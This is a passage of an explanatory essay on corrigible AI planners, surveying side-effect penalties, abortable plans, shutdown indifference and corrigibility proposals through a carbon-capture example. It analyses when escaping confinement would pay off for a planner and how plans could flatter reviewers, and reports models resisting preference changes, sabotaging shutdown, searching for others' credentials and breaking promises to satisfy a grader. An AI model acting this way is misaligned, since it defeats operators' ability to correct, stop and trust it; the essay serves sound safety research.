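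The essay sets a stricter standard by comparing a corrigible AI to a good tool, which solves its problem and does little else wherever people use it. A screwdriver that sprays flames out of the back is a bad tool because many screws are in wooden buildings. Ruthenis replied that industrial drills vibrate and make noise, and that a corrigible AI may also have side effects if its operators know about them and approve. Ruthenis's standard is more realistic because every plan has some side effects, but it requires a complete list of them.

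### Why people cannot name them all

The critic of the fusion-plant proposal showed how quickly a list of side effects grows. After radiation, toxic chemicals and waste heat, the critic added magnets that disturb nearby electronics, an escaped nanobot that copies itself across the world, and a second AI that fills the universe with fusion reactors. To write a complete list, people would have to imagine every way of building the plant, including the ways they wanted the AI to discover.

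Examples of bad results have the same weakness as written prohibitions. The Alignment Forum's entry *conservative concept* describes teaching an AI to make burritos. If the trainers show it one burrito poisoned with botulinum, it may not learn to avoid ricin, and if they show it both, it may still not learn to avoid radioactive iodine.

Ruthenis hopes the AI's own list can be short. In this view, only a fairly small set of an action's consequences is predictable, and the rest is noise that even a superintelligent AI could not foresee. But it would be a mistake to leave out whatever the AI can't predict in detail. In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky asks whether such a rule would permit releasing poison as long as nobody knows who will get hurt. The nanofactory's planner may be unable to predict which villagers will fall ill, but it can predict that about forty will, and the list should include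 that prediction.

### Effects already in the planner's model

In traditional planning software, an engineer writes the goal and the model together, so the model tends to contain only what matters for the goal. A model learned from data may contain thousands of facts that the person setting the goal has never looked at. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, see both a risk and an opportunity in this. The goal may omit a side effect, such as a robot breaking a vase, because people forget it could happen, don't know how to refer to the vase in the model's vocabulary, or expect the software to have common sense. But if the model predicts that the vase will break, the planner can detect this even though the goal doesn't mention vases.

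In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal concerns only the factory, but the model records which squares have oil on them, so a planner can find a route on which the truck cleans up a few squares and lets the animals pass.

The researchers describe planners that minimise one of three quantities:

- the number of possible goals that the plan puts out of reach for others
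- the number of goals that others can no longer achieve if they carry on with their usual behaviour
- the number of facts in the model that the plan changes

Counting changed facts doesn't require knowing what anyone wants, but it gives every change the same weight, so repainting a thousand pipes would count a thousand times as much as poisoning one well. Counting blocked goals comes much closer to measuring harm, but someone has to supply the goals, and in the truck example the researchers wrote them by hand.

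Klassen and colleagues also wrote the truck's model by hand, so the example shows what a planner could do with a good learned model but doesn't show that existing training produces one. A model that has learned only how fast trucks travel cannot represent oil. They therefore want developers to train models on more of an action's effects than any one goal requires. In the loop, a world model trained only to predict the planner's score would leave the AI with almost nothing to put in the second part of its list.

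A planner can also ask people which features of the world it may safely change, or offer several different plans and let them choose. When choosing among plans, a person who knows about a side effect missing from the model can avoid it. Both methods take up the operators' time, and the loop already uses a lot of it.

### Penalising lost options

An impact penalty lowers a plan's score according to how much the plan changes the world, without anyone naming the changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the new score as

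reward − β × d

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The designers choose β. It should be large enough to stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, and small enough to let it break eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to bring about other states:

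d = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(c; x), 0)

The sum is over all N possible states x, c is the current state, and b is the baseline state. R(c; x) is how easily the agent can get from c to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the stream beside the nanofactory can be clean or polluted, the soil can be clean or polluted, and the gate can be open or shut. That makes eight states, and an AI that does nothing now could still bring about any of them. If the waste permanently pollutes both the stream and the soil, the AI can reach only two states, so d = 6/8 = 0.75. If the waste pollutes only the stream, d = 4/8 = 0.5. A cruder measure, based only on whether the AI can return to the baseline, would give the maximum of 1 in both cases, so an AI that had polluted the stream would have no reason to spare the soil.

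With β set at 0.2, the penalty changes which plan wins:

| Plan | Original score | d | Score with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Nanofactory, untreated waste | 0.665 | 0.75 | 0.515 |
| Nanofactory, treated waste | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |

The planner now treats the waste, even though its instructions don't mention waste. But it incurs no penalty for the leftover machines, because they add to what the AI can do and relative reachability penalizes only losses.

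### Penalising new powers as well

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency*, counts gains too. Designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. The agent is not supposed to pursue them, but it pays a penalty for any change in how well it could. For an action a in situation s,

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could go on to earn under auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

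reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ for doing nothing, which makes the penalty independent of the units. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

Take three auxiliary goals for the carbon-capture AI: keeping the stream clean, making solvents and making explosives. If the AI does nothing, it could earn 5, 3 and 2 on them, so the scale is 10. The table treats each plan as a single action, with λ at 0.2 and invented figures:

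| Plan | Attainable on the three goals | Penalty ÷ scale | Original score | Score with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 5, 4, 2 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Nanofactory, treated waste | 5, 7, 6 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Nanofactory that can make only the capture material | 5, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The planner now prefers machines that can make nothing else, which deals with much of the worry about leftovers and control.

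Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals also work, so designers don't have to name a danger in advance by including explosives among the goals. In one test, five random goals were enough. Their explanation is that very different goals often depend on the same things. For example, breaking a factory's equipment makes it harder to produce almost anything.

They compared AUP with an ordinary learner and with the original version of relative reachability in five small grids:

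| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then undoing the rescue | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

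The off-switch case shows why gains in ability should count as well as losses. Escaping shutdown greatly increases what the agent can do, so AUP penalises it, whereas a measure of losses permits it. However, this version of AUP had a perfect model of the grid. A version that learned without a model disabled the switch because it looked only one step ahead and missed most of the effect. Turner and colleagues also expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their other design choices, so the table is better evidence for those choices than for the general superiority of AUP.

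The main choice in designing a side-effect penalty is the baseline, the state with which the world is compared. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant example, an agent that compares the world with its starting state takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent avoids this, but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another example, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty keeps growing while the vase is intact, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

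Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the agent's reason to put the vase back on the belt. The agent must also simulate what happens later, or it could place a vase on the belt and receive no penalty when the vase eventually falls. Doing nothing may still be a poor standard. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

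### When a small impact is the wrong aim

In his list of principles, Yudkowsky warns that an AI told to keep its impact small might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, because the patient would have died without the cure. *Low impact* describes a planet-wide version, in which the AI cures cancer and kills enough people to keep the annual death rate unchanged.

This is the vase problem on a larger scale, and comparing one action at a time only partly solves it. That comparison gives the AI no reason to kill a patient it has already cured. But if a single drug destroys the tumour and stops the heart a month later, a simulation of its effects ends with the patient dead, much as it would have without treatment. The drug may therefore carry a smaller penalty than a real cure.

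Yudkowsky's other example is an AI that freezes the universe into whatever state its measure defines as the smallest impact. Just switching on an AI changes where people go and how the air moves. To cancel these changes, an AI might spread across galaxies, pushing everything back to where it would have been, or alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had never acted. Minimizing a penalty meant to limit the AI's reach would then require enormous power.

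A measure can also fail by penalising everything equally. Weather is chaotic, so any action eventually moves almost all the air in the atmosphere. If this gives every plan the same penalty D, subtracting λD from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and the planner behaves as if it had no penalty. This could be hard to notice in advance, because a weak AI with a simple model of the world would not yet predict these distant effects and would pass its tests.

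An impact measure that compares acting with doing nothing can fail when two AIs serve as each other's backup. Each can reason that the other would do the work without it, so its own impact is almost zero, even when the work they do together changes the world. Yudkowsky credits this problem to Armstrong.

The underlying difficulty in these cases is deciding which consequences should carry no penalty. Operators want the death rate to fall after a cure, but they can't exempt everything that follows from the task's success, because that would also exempt leftover nanomachines that keep copying themselves. One suggestion is to exempt effects that most ways of doing the task would have. This would exempt the orders that rival suppliers lose whichever good capture material succeeds, but not self-copying machines, which only a few plans leave behind. Arbital also gives a counterexample to this rule.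 An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radiation, not settle for a typical amount.

If nobody can draw this line without human values, an impact measure could still help the operators choose which effects to review. The AI would sort a plan's effects by size and ask about the largest. The loop needs a cut-off like this for its second list, and using the measure this way is much safer than having the AI minimise it, since an error would lead to an unnecessary question instead of steering the plan. The method fails if the measure rates an important effect as small, so operators should probably also review a random sample of the small effects.

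### From grid worlds to language models

Exact relative reachability compares every state with every other, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond grid worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still describes impact measures as limited to fairly simple environments, because they need to observe the state of the world. Research that year continued to build on the older designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, compares each action with doing nothing and penalises only the harmful changes.

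Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that can't see everything by calculating the penalty from the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Low impact ranks fourth of five aims, after deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and ahead of the task. The paper proves that the higher aims take priority when they conflict with the task, and that small errors in learning them lead only to a limited chance of failure. With this ranking, designers don't have to weigh impact against reward, but it could stop an agent from doing a useful task that needs a large change.

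*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied language models' side effects by testing finished agents, for instance with simulated tools. But some have begun to penalize side effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from smaller models and adjust the strength of the penalty after each observed harm. In a text adventure game, this cut avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. They acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. If a nanofactory escaped, adjusting the penalty afterward would be too late.

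*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty reduced harm in trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Telling agents instead about the downstream errors their changes had caused appeared to let them keep helping in safer ways. This gives some support for telling a planner which side effect the operators rejected, as the loop does, in addition to penalizing it for impact in general.

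### Preferring ordinary means

Designers can also reduce the number of side effects before anyone has to measure them. One way is conservatism, Yudkowsky's rule of using an ordinary banana where one will do. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a version for plans, in which the AI looks for plans similar to ones people have already whitelisted, or to events that have already happened in its environment.

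In the carbon-capture example, this favours the conventional plant. It can still cause harm, but engineers know what chemical plants emit, inspectors know where to look, and courts have dealt with neighbours' complaints before. The operators can therefore list most of its side effects from experience instead of relying on the AI to identify them.

The rule has to make the AI compare how things come about as well as how they look. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* points out that a safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical photographs. The nanofactory and the conventional plant might likewise produce identical capture material, and an AI that compared only the product would treat both as ordinary. Scale also matters, because ten thousand ordinary plants on one river would have effects that no single plant has had.

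### Keeping effects inside a boundary

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made locality a major principle in his answer to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. The AI should avoid affecting, optimising or reasoning about anything outside a limited region of space and time. That region should not contain the AI's users, other people, other powerful agents or the AI's own hardware.

The rule against reasoning about what is outside the region makes manipulation less likely, as behaviourism does. An AI that doesn't optimise the distant future also has less reason to gather resources for it. But Wentworth notes that the rules conflict in any reasonably complex case, because an AI can't avoid accidental effects outside the region without reasoning about what is there.

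Suppose the nanofactory stands in a sealed hall, and the AI's model ends at the walls. The AI then can't predict where waste goes after it seeps through the floor. To learn that the waste will reach a village well, the AI needs a model of the groundwater, the well and the people who drink from it. Extending the model to the village would let the AI protect the villagers, but would also give it the knowledge to influence them.

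Wentworth would choose tasks where the rules don't conflict, and have the AI stop with an informative error when they do. He accepts that such a system probably won't do anything directly useful at first, and hopes that its errors will make people less confused. Alternatively, a separate questioner could model the village and report only to the operators, while the planner continues to model only the hall.

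People could also reason about the outside world themselves and whitelist what may cross the boundary, such as only tested blocks of capture material and a fixed amount of heat. The AI must still predict whether the walls will hold, and the material must eventually leave the hall to capture any carbon dioxide. Locality therefore suits designing and making the material much better than deciding how the world should use it.

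### Plans that people can stop

Switching off an AI does not stop what it has already built. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that makes self-copying nanomachines to paint a car pink. The machines may keep working after the AI is shut down. In an abortable plan, an abort instruction also makes every machine, including the copies, destroy itself with very little further action by the AI. The AI has to design for this from the start, so that a plan aborted partway through has little lasting effect.

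When machines can copy themselves, an abort signal that misses even a small fraction of them can fail. If their number doubles every hour, one machine becomes about a billion in 30 hours. A signal that stops 99.9% of them leaves about a million running, and ten hours later there are a billion again. A safer design would make each machine stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, so that a lost signal halts the work. The same requirement applies to any other AI that the original AI creates, and Nayebi's criteria for corrigibility require such sub-agents to respect shutdown commands.

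Another reason the loop needs abortable plans is that the AI may discover a new causal pathway halfway through one. Ruthenis wants it to then seek urgent approval and safely halt in the meantime, using a procedure it has already worked out with its operators. Without that procedure, the operators would be reviewing a side effect while it was happening.

Stopping a plant can also do damage, for example if its tanks are full of unstable chemicals, and it doesn't remove waste already in the river. Repairs can have side effects too. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) asks people to judge how well agents repair harm on a computer, and one criterion is whether the repair causes new harm, such as downtime. Operators should therefore ask for the pathways of the abort procedure as well as the plan, and test that procedure while there are still only a few machines. They also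 have to decide who controls the shutdown signal, because someone could send it to shut down the factory or block it to keep the factory running.

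## Whether the planner would keep to the approved pathways

Operators can veto only what an AI shows them, and by then it has already done most of its thinking. The critic of the contractor analogy in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* thought the danger might come during that thinking. Even a planner that waits for the operators' decision needs a reason to respect a veto, and researchers disagree about what could give it one.

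### Danger before the proposal

The critic's argument has four premises:

1. The AI does some of its planning with nobody watching, since otherwise people would be doing the whole job.
2. Beyond a certain level of originality, an AI makes good plans only if it "wants" to make them.
3. Escaping from confinement would help it plan.
4. The AI knows this or can work it out, and it can reason from ends to means.

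If all four hold, the AI will try to escape, and for the same reason it may deceive people or seek power.

Operators can't monitor every thought the AI has, but they can control what leaves the machine. In the engineer's design, the AI starts with a package of data about its task and has to ask for anything more. Separate hardware blocks unapproved network traffic, and the operators wipe the AI's memory after each task. The critic thought it far-fetched that such confinement, or tools for reading the AI's motives, would be good enough. Many current agents have much looser limits. For example, one coding agent searched for other people's credentials when it couldn't log in.

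Another contributor suggested giving the AI a fixed amount of computation for each decision. That limit also has to cover the computation used in carrying out a plan. Otherwise, the AI could propose a short program that copies the AI onto other machines without the limit.

The claim about wanting does not hold for every planner. A chess program finds original moves but never tries to get a faster computer, because its only options are chess moves and its model contains only the board. One answer in the thread argues that an AI searching a closed model of how crystals conduct electricity could likewise find a new superconductor without considering anything outside the model. The claim is much more plausible for an AI that also chooses its own research steps by their expected results. Designing a capture molecule in a simulator may not require such an AI, but designing, testing and financing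 a factory probably does.

Whether a planner would benefit from escaping its confinement depends on the task. Suppose a confined planner can score 0.54, escaping would give it ten times the computing power and raise its score to 0.60, and a failed escape would end the project with a score of zero. Trying to escape then raises the expected score only if the chance of success is above 90% (0.54 ÷ 0.60). On a harder task, where the confined planner scores only 0.10 and the escaped one still scores 0.60, the threshold falls to about 17%. With these invented figures, confinement is a weaker deterrent on the harder task, where a powerful AI is needed more.

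Designers could try to keep the AI from knowing about its confinement, or about people. According to the same answer in the thread, this is fragile because "ignorance incentivizes learning". Suppose the operators stop a fifth of the AI's projects, but its model contains no operators. Its predictions will be wrong a fifth of the time, and anything that helps it predict the stoppages will improve its results. Training can therefore recreate the missing knowledge in a different form.

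The suggested remedy is to let the AI learn an accurate model but make its decisions using an edited copy, whose predictions about people are vague and never improve. The AI must also use this copy to judge the value of new information, so that the planner expects to learn nothing about people and has no reason to study them. The answer did not include a way to stop one part of the AI from learning to compensate for a restriction on another.

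The argument therefore doesn't show that every planner would try to escape, but operators would still need a whitelist of what the AI may use while planning. They should treat a request for more data or computing power as a pathway that needs their approval.

### Whether a plan is chosen for its effect on readers

Submitting a plan also affects the world. In an older forum argument about separating planning from execution, one participant called this a fatal flaw, arguing that the people who carry out the plan are in effect part of the AI's machinery, so an unfriendly superintelligence could win with plans alone.

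Another participant replied that a fast search does not have to consider how its output affects people. Suppose someone asks a planner for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible. The planner could rank plans by how many paperclips would result if someone carried them out, or by how many would result if someone read them, and only the second ranking would favor persuasive writing.

The original figures for the three carbon-capture plans show the difference:

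| Plan | Chance of success if people carry it out | Chance of success if people read it and decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Nanofactory | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Flattering | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The flattering plan ranks first only when the planner takes its readers' reactions into account. The first participant accepted this distinction for a newly built planner but didn't expect it to last. People discourage plans they dislike, and a system that adapts to this ends up choosing plans by how people respond. The loop has the same risk because the planner learns in the fourth step what the operators rejected.

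One design in the 2022 thread would keep the two rankings apart. The AI plans as if it were giving orders to perfectly faithful servants, but critical operators read the orders. Like Holtman's edited planning worlds, this removes the AI's reason to flatter anyone. But it also ranks the nanofactory first, so the operators would still need their veto. The AI might also choose a plan that real workers could not carry out, because they tire and misread valves.

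### Obeying a veto without trying to prevent it

A commenter in the same thread described the central problem of corrigibility as how to say "If A, then prefer B" instead of "Prefer (if A, then B)". In the loop, A is a veto and B is a plan that respects it. A planner with the first kind of preference changes its plan when it receives a veto, while a planner with the second kind also compares the worlds with and without a veto and may prefer one of them.

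Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, spent years on a version of this problem. They wanted an AI that pursues one goal until someone presses a shutdown button and another goal afterwards. Code that swaps the goals isn't enough, because an AI that still has the first goal will protect it by guarding the button or deleting the code. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post, reprints their account from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

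Combining the goals into one that depends on the button creates the second kind of preference. In the carbon-capture example, the planner's best score is 0.76 without a veto on praise and 0.54 with one, so it gains 0.22 by preventing the veto. Designers could compensate by adding 0.22 to its score whenever a veto arrives. But suppose a new operator who dislikes praise joins the team, and the flattering plan's score falls to 0.60. The planner would still score 0.76 with a veto, so it would now gain 0.16 by provoking one.

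The MIRI researchers objected that a further repair amounts to making the AI believe nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI might arrange for every setback to frighten its user into pressing the button, because it would then conclude that the setbacks won't happen. A commenter on the post thought an older proposal, with a known correction, already solved the narrow problem of swapping goals, so the question isn't settled.

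Even perfect indifference would leave out much of what operators need. In 2023, Carey and Everitt set out three conditions for safe shutdown, which Nayebi restates:

- **Obedience:** the AI shuts down when a person tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** the person gives that instruction whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, given what they know.
- **Caution:** shutting down straight away does no harm on average.

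Carey and Everitt proved that if an AI and its overseer meet all three conditions, people are no worse off, on average, than if the AI had been shut down immediately. Indifference helps with obedience, but it gives the AI no reason to keep anyone informed. If a nanofactory is leaking, an indifferent planner neither gains nor loses by reporting it. Nayebi likewise notes that indifference doesn't make an AI honest or ensure that the AIs it builds obey.

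Their conditions concern shutdown, but we can easily apply them to pathways. The planner must drop a vetoed pathway, the operators must know enough to veto the right ones, and switching to another plan must be safe. The loop's list helps the operators know which pathways to veto, but a planner that is merely indifferent to vetoes has no reason to write the list well.

### Preferences about the course of action

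Byrnes argued in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that a planner can care about how it reaches its goal as well as about the final state of the world. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and then another cent to swap back. This is self-defeating if the customer only cares which pizza they end up with, but it makes sense if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

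Byrnes's planner scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the two scores. The word "remain" matters because an AI could take power from people now and return it much later. The final state would look fine, but people would not have remained in control.

How the planner combines the scores also matters. Suppose it takes a weighted average of these invented figures:

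| Plan | Goal | Control | Equal weights | Goal weighted four times as heavily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Flattering | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Nanofactory, started without approval | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Changing the weights reverses the order. If the goal score has no upper limit, as with a count of paperclips, a large enough gain outweighs any loss of control.

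This proposal fits the loop most directly of all those here. A pathway is part of a course of action, so designers could add a score for "this plan uses no vetoed pathway". Such a score would also give the planner a reason not to remove the restriction. Byrnes points out that a plan to stop being corrigible would score very badly on control, so the AI would reject it. He admits that this doesn't rule out an accidental change.

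The harder problem is the concept of being "in control", which Byrnes expects an AI to learn from books and videos, much as people do. In strange situations, where the ideas that make up the concept no longer fit together, the AI could rate a plan lower or ask someone. He called this an important open question. A critic in the comments wanted him to define the preference mathematically for a toy world, so that others could look for flaws. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI papers had already considered goals defined over whole histories, and Byrnes accepted this.

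### Whether the preference would last

The MIRI researchers call corrigibility "anti-natural" because it works against the skills that make an AI capable. Solving hard problems means finding strategies that nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and a forbidden pathway is an obstacle to a planner. They expect training to produce a brittle imitation of corrigibility that passes the tests and fails once the AI is much more capable. This is a stronger claim than the nearest unblocked strategy problem, since it predicts that the planner will stop respecting the veto.

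*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. A commenter replied that follow-up research had found equally capable models that didn't behave this way, so capability alone could not be the cause. The same commenter mentioned Palisade Research tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and cited an investigation by Neel Nanda, who attributed the sabotage to the models' confusion about their instructions.

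An employee of Palisade answered that confusion didn't explain all of the interference. Some models still interfered when told explicitly which order took priority, and they did so more often when that instruction was in the developer's prompt than when it was in the user's.

Kulveit and others also questioned the theory, much of which assumes agents with consistent preferences that maximise expected utility. Kulveit thought this was a poor description of people, companies and language models. The experiments are evidence against the idea that every sufficiently capable model will resist correction, but they are weaker evidence about a planner that developers have rewarded for finishing long tasks. The versions of o3 described earlier are closer to that case, since the late version usually broke its promise when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the job.

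### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms would avoid the conflict by giving the AI no goal except being corrigible. An AI that also has a goal of its own, even an ethical one, has a reason to protect that goal from its operators. If training gives it a slightly wrong idea of ethics, it may resist correction because of that idea.

He also hopes that small errors will correct themselves. Suppose training produces an AI that defers to its operators about everything except its own memory. It would still help them look for faults, and each repair would make it more helpful. An AI that wants paperclips and, by mistake, a few staples has no such tendency, and would probably resist changes to either goal.

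The same training also teaches the AI to be competent, which includes protecting itself from interference. In a comment on the MIRI material, Harms said he didn't know whether this pressure was stronger than the pull towards corrigibility. He saw no reason for the MIRI researchers' confidence that it was stronger, but he wouldn't bet his career on the opposite, "much less the world". A critic said the idea would be hard to test because an AI with some other goal would imitate corrigibility for as long as people were testing it.

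If the approach worked, the AI would follow a restriction on pathways as it would any other instruction. It should also tell its operators about pathways they had missed. But it would have no moral limits of its own. If told to build a biological weapon, Harms's ideal agent would check several times that its operators understood the consequences, and then build it. A ban on dangerous pathways would therefore last only as long as the operators wanted it to. Designers also could not simply write the goal down, because Harms considers his formal measure of corrigibility critically flawed.

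### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's ranking of five aims, mentioned earlier, makes the task too unimportant to outweigh safety. His first theorem concerns a single round in which the AI sees only part of the situation. It can act at once, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the AI off. Its total score is

α₁ × deference + α₂ × switch access + α₃ × truth + α₄ × low impact + α₅ × task

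Deference is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting down without asking. Truth is +1 or −1. Switch access and low impact run from 0 down to −1, and the task score lies between −B and B. The weights fall from α₁ to α₅, and the gaps between them must satisfy

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the smallest penalty for an irreversible step. If B is 1 and c is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet the conditions. An AI that waits but lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails completely at the task scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. One that acts without asking but does everything else perfectly scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. Waiting is therefore always better. Nayebi proves that an AI which maximises this total waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps.

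The theorem assumes that the AI maximises exactly this total and that every message has a definite truth value. If the AI has to learn the scores, the chance of a violation is at most Cε, where ε is the loss from imperfect planning plus four times the largest error in the total score. With the weights above, C is 3.2, so keeping this bound at 3.2% would require the total to be accurate to 0.0025 on a scale from −29 to 17, even with perfect planning. Nayebi's proof that the AI benefits people on average also assumes vigilance and caution, which are partly the operators' responsibility.

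A further theorem covers many steps, but only under severe assumptions. In the version from July 2025, every safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). M is the sum of the first four weights and Bα₅, and the discount factor γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. The conditions on the weights make M more than 4.5 times α₄, while the smallest margin is less than α₄, so 9γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1 and γ must be below 0.1. A reward five steps away then counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of an immediate one. The theorem's upper bound on the chance of failure also grows more than tenfold with each extra step. Operators can therefore learn very little from it about an AI that plans a factory over several months.

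No general test can determine whether an AI that somebody has tampered with will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this using a hypothetical AI that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running, because no method can predict whether every program will stop. Checking the AI's behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

The ranking covers shutdown and the approval of individual actions, but it doesn't produce the loop's list. A message counts as truthful if every statement in it is true, so an AI that says nothing gets a full score for truthfulness. Designers could add a score for avoiding vetoed pathways and rank it above the task, but the AI would need to recognise those pathways accurately.

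The scheme also does little to help correct a mistaken goal. In a later version, published in 2026, Nayebi penalises the AI for changing its own values or getting people to change them. This protects the ranking from the AI, but it gives the AI no reason to tell anyone that the ranking is wrong.

### Goals that accept updates

Hudson focuses more on correction. In the Corrigibility Transformation, the AI can refuse any update without penalty. It scores each action as if it had refused the update, then adds a small bonus for accepting.

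Making the AI short-sighted would not be enough to stop it from blocking updates. Suppose designers immediately reward it according to the total reward it predicts under its old goal. Actions that block updates still have higher predicted totals, so the AI blocks updates to get the larger immediate reward. Preventing this requires both the free refusal and the altered score. The AI must also predict the total as if it would keep pursuing its old goal, even though it will actually pursue the new one.

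Hudson's proof that this does not reduce performance assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the AI has. This assumption could be false if people treat a corrigible AI differently, though Hudson expects them to cooperate with it more. The protection applies only to updates that arrive through designated channels, so the AI is still free to resist a hacker.

A corrigible AI might still build a successor that refuses updates. Hudson's extension gives every AI the power to refuse updates to all its descendants, so updating an AI requires its consent and that of every AI it descends from. The extension then removes the reason to refuse, as in the original method. It also penalises actions that create AIs without this property. Someone still has to define when an AI has created another one, which is difficult when it can write and run ordinary programs.

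Hudson tested the method in two grid worlds. In one, an agent could disable both legitimate and illegitimate shutdown signals on its way to a target, but the designers wanted it to disable only the illegitimate ones. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only those. Agents with ordinary training almost never did, and neither did agents that were rewarded for updates or could not refuse legitimate updates.

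In the other, an agent earned rewards for ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent behaved most like one trained without updates. Giving the agent a large reward for being updated worked nearly as well, except that it sometimes passed by ripe fruit to pick supervised unripe fruit and get the update.

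The test mentioned earlier, in which Hudson had language models write code, shows that they can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but not whether training would instil it.

The transformation covers correction and shutdown but does not itself restrict pathways. It keeps the original ranking of actions, so the flattering plan would still rank first, at 0.76 plus the bonus. Operators could send their veto as an update that replaces the planner's goal with a path-specific one. The planner would then have no reason to resist the veto, but it would keep flattering them until the update arrived.
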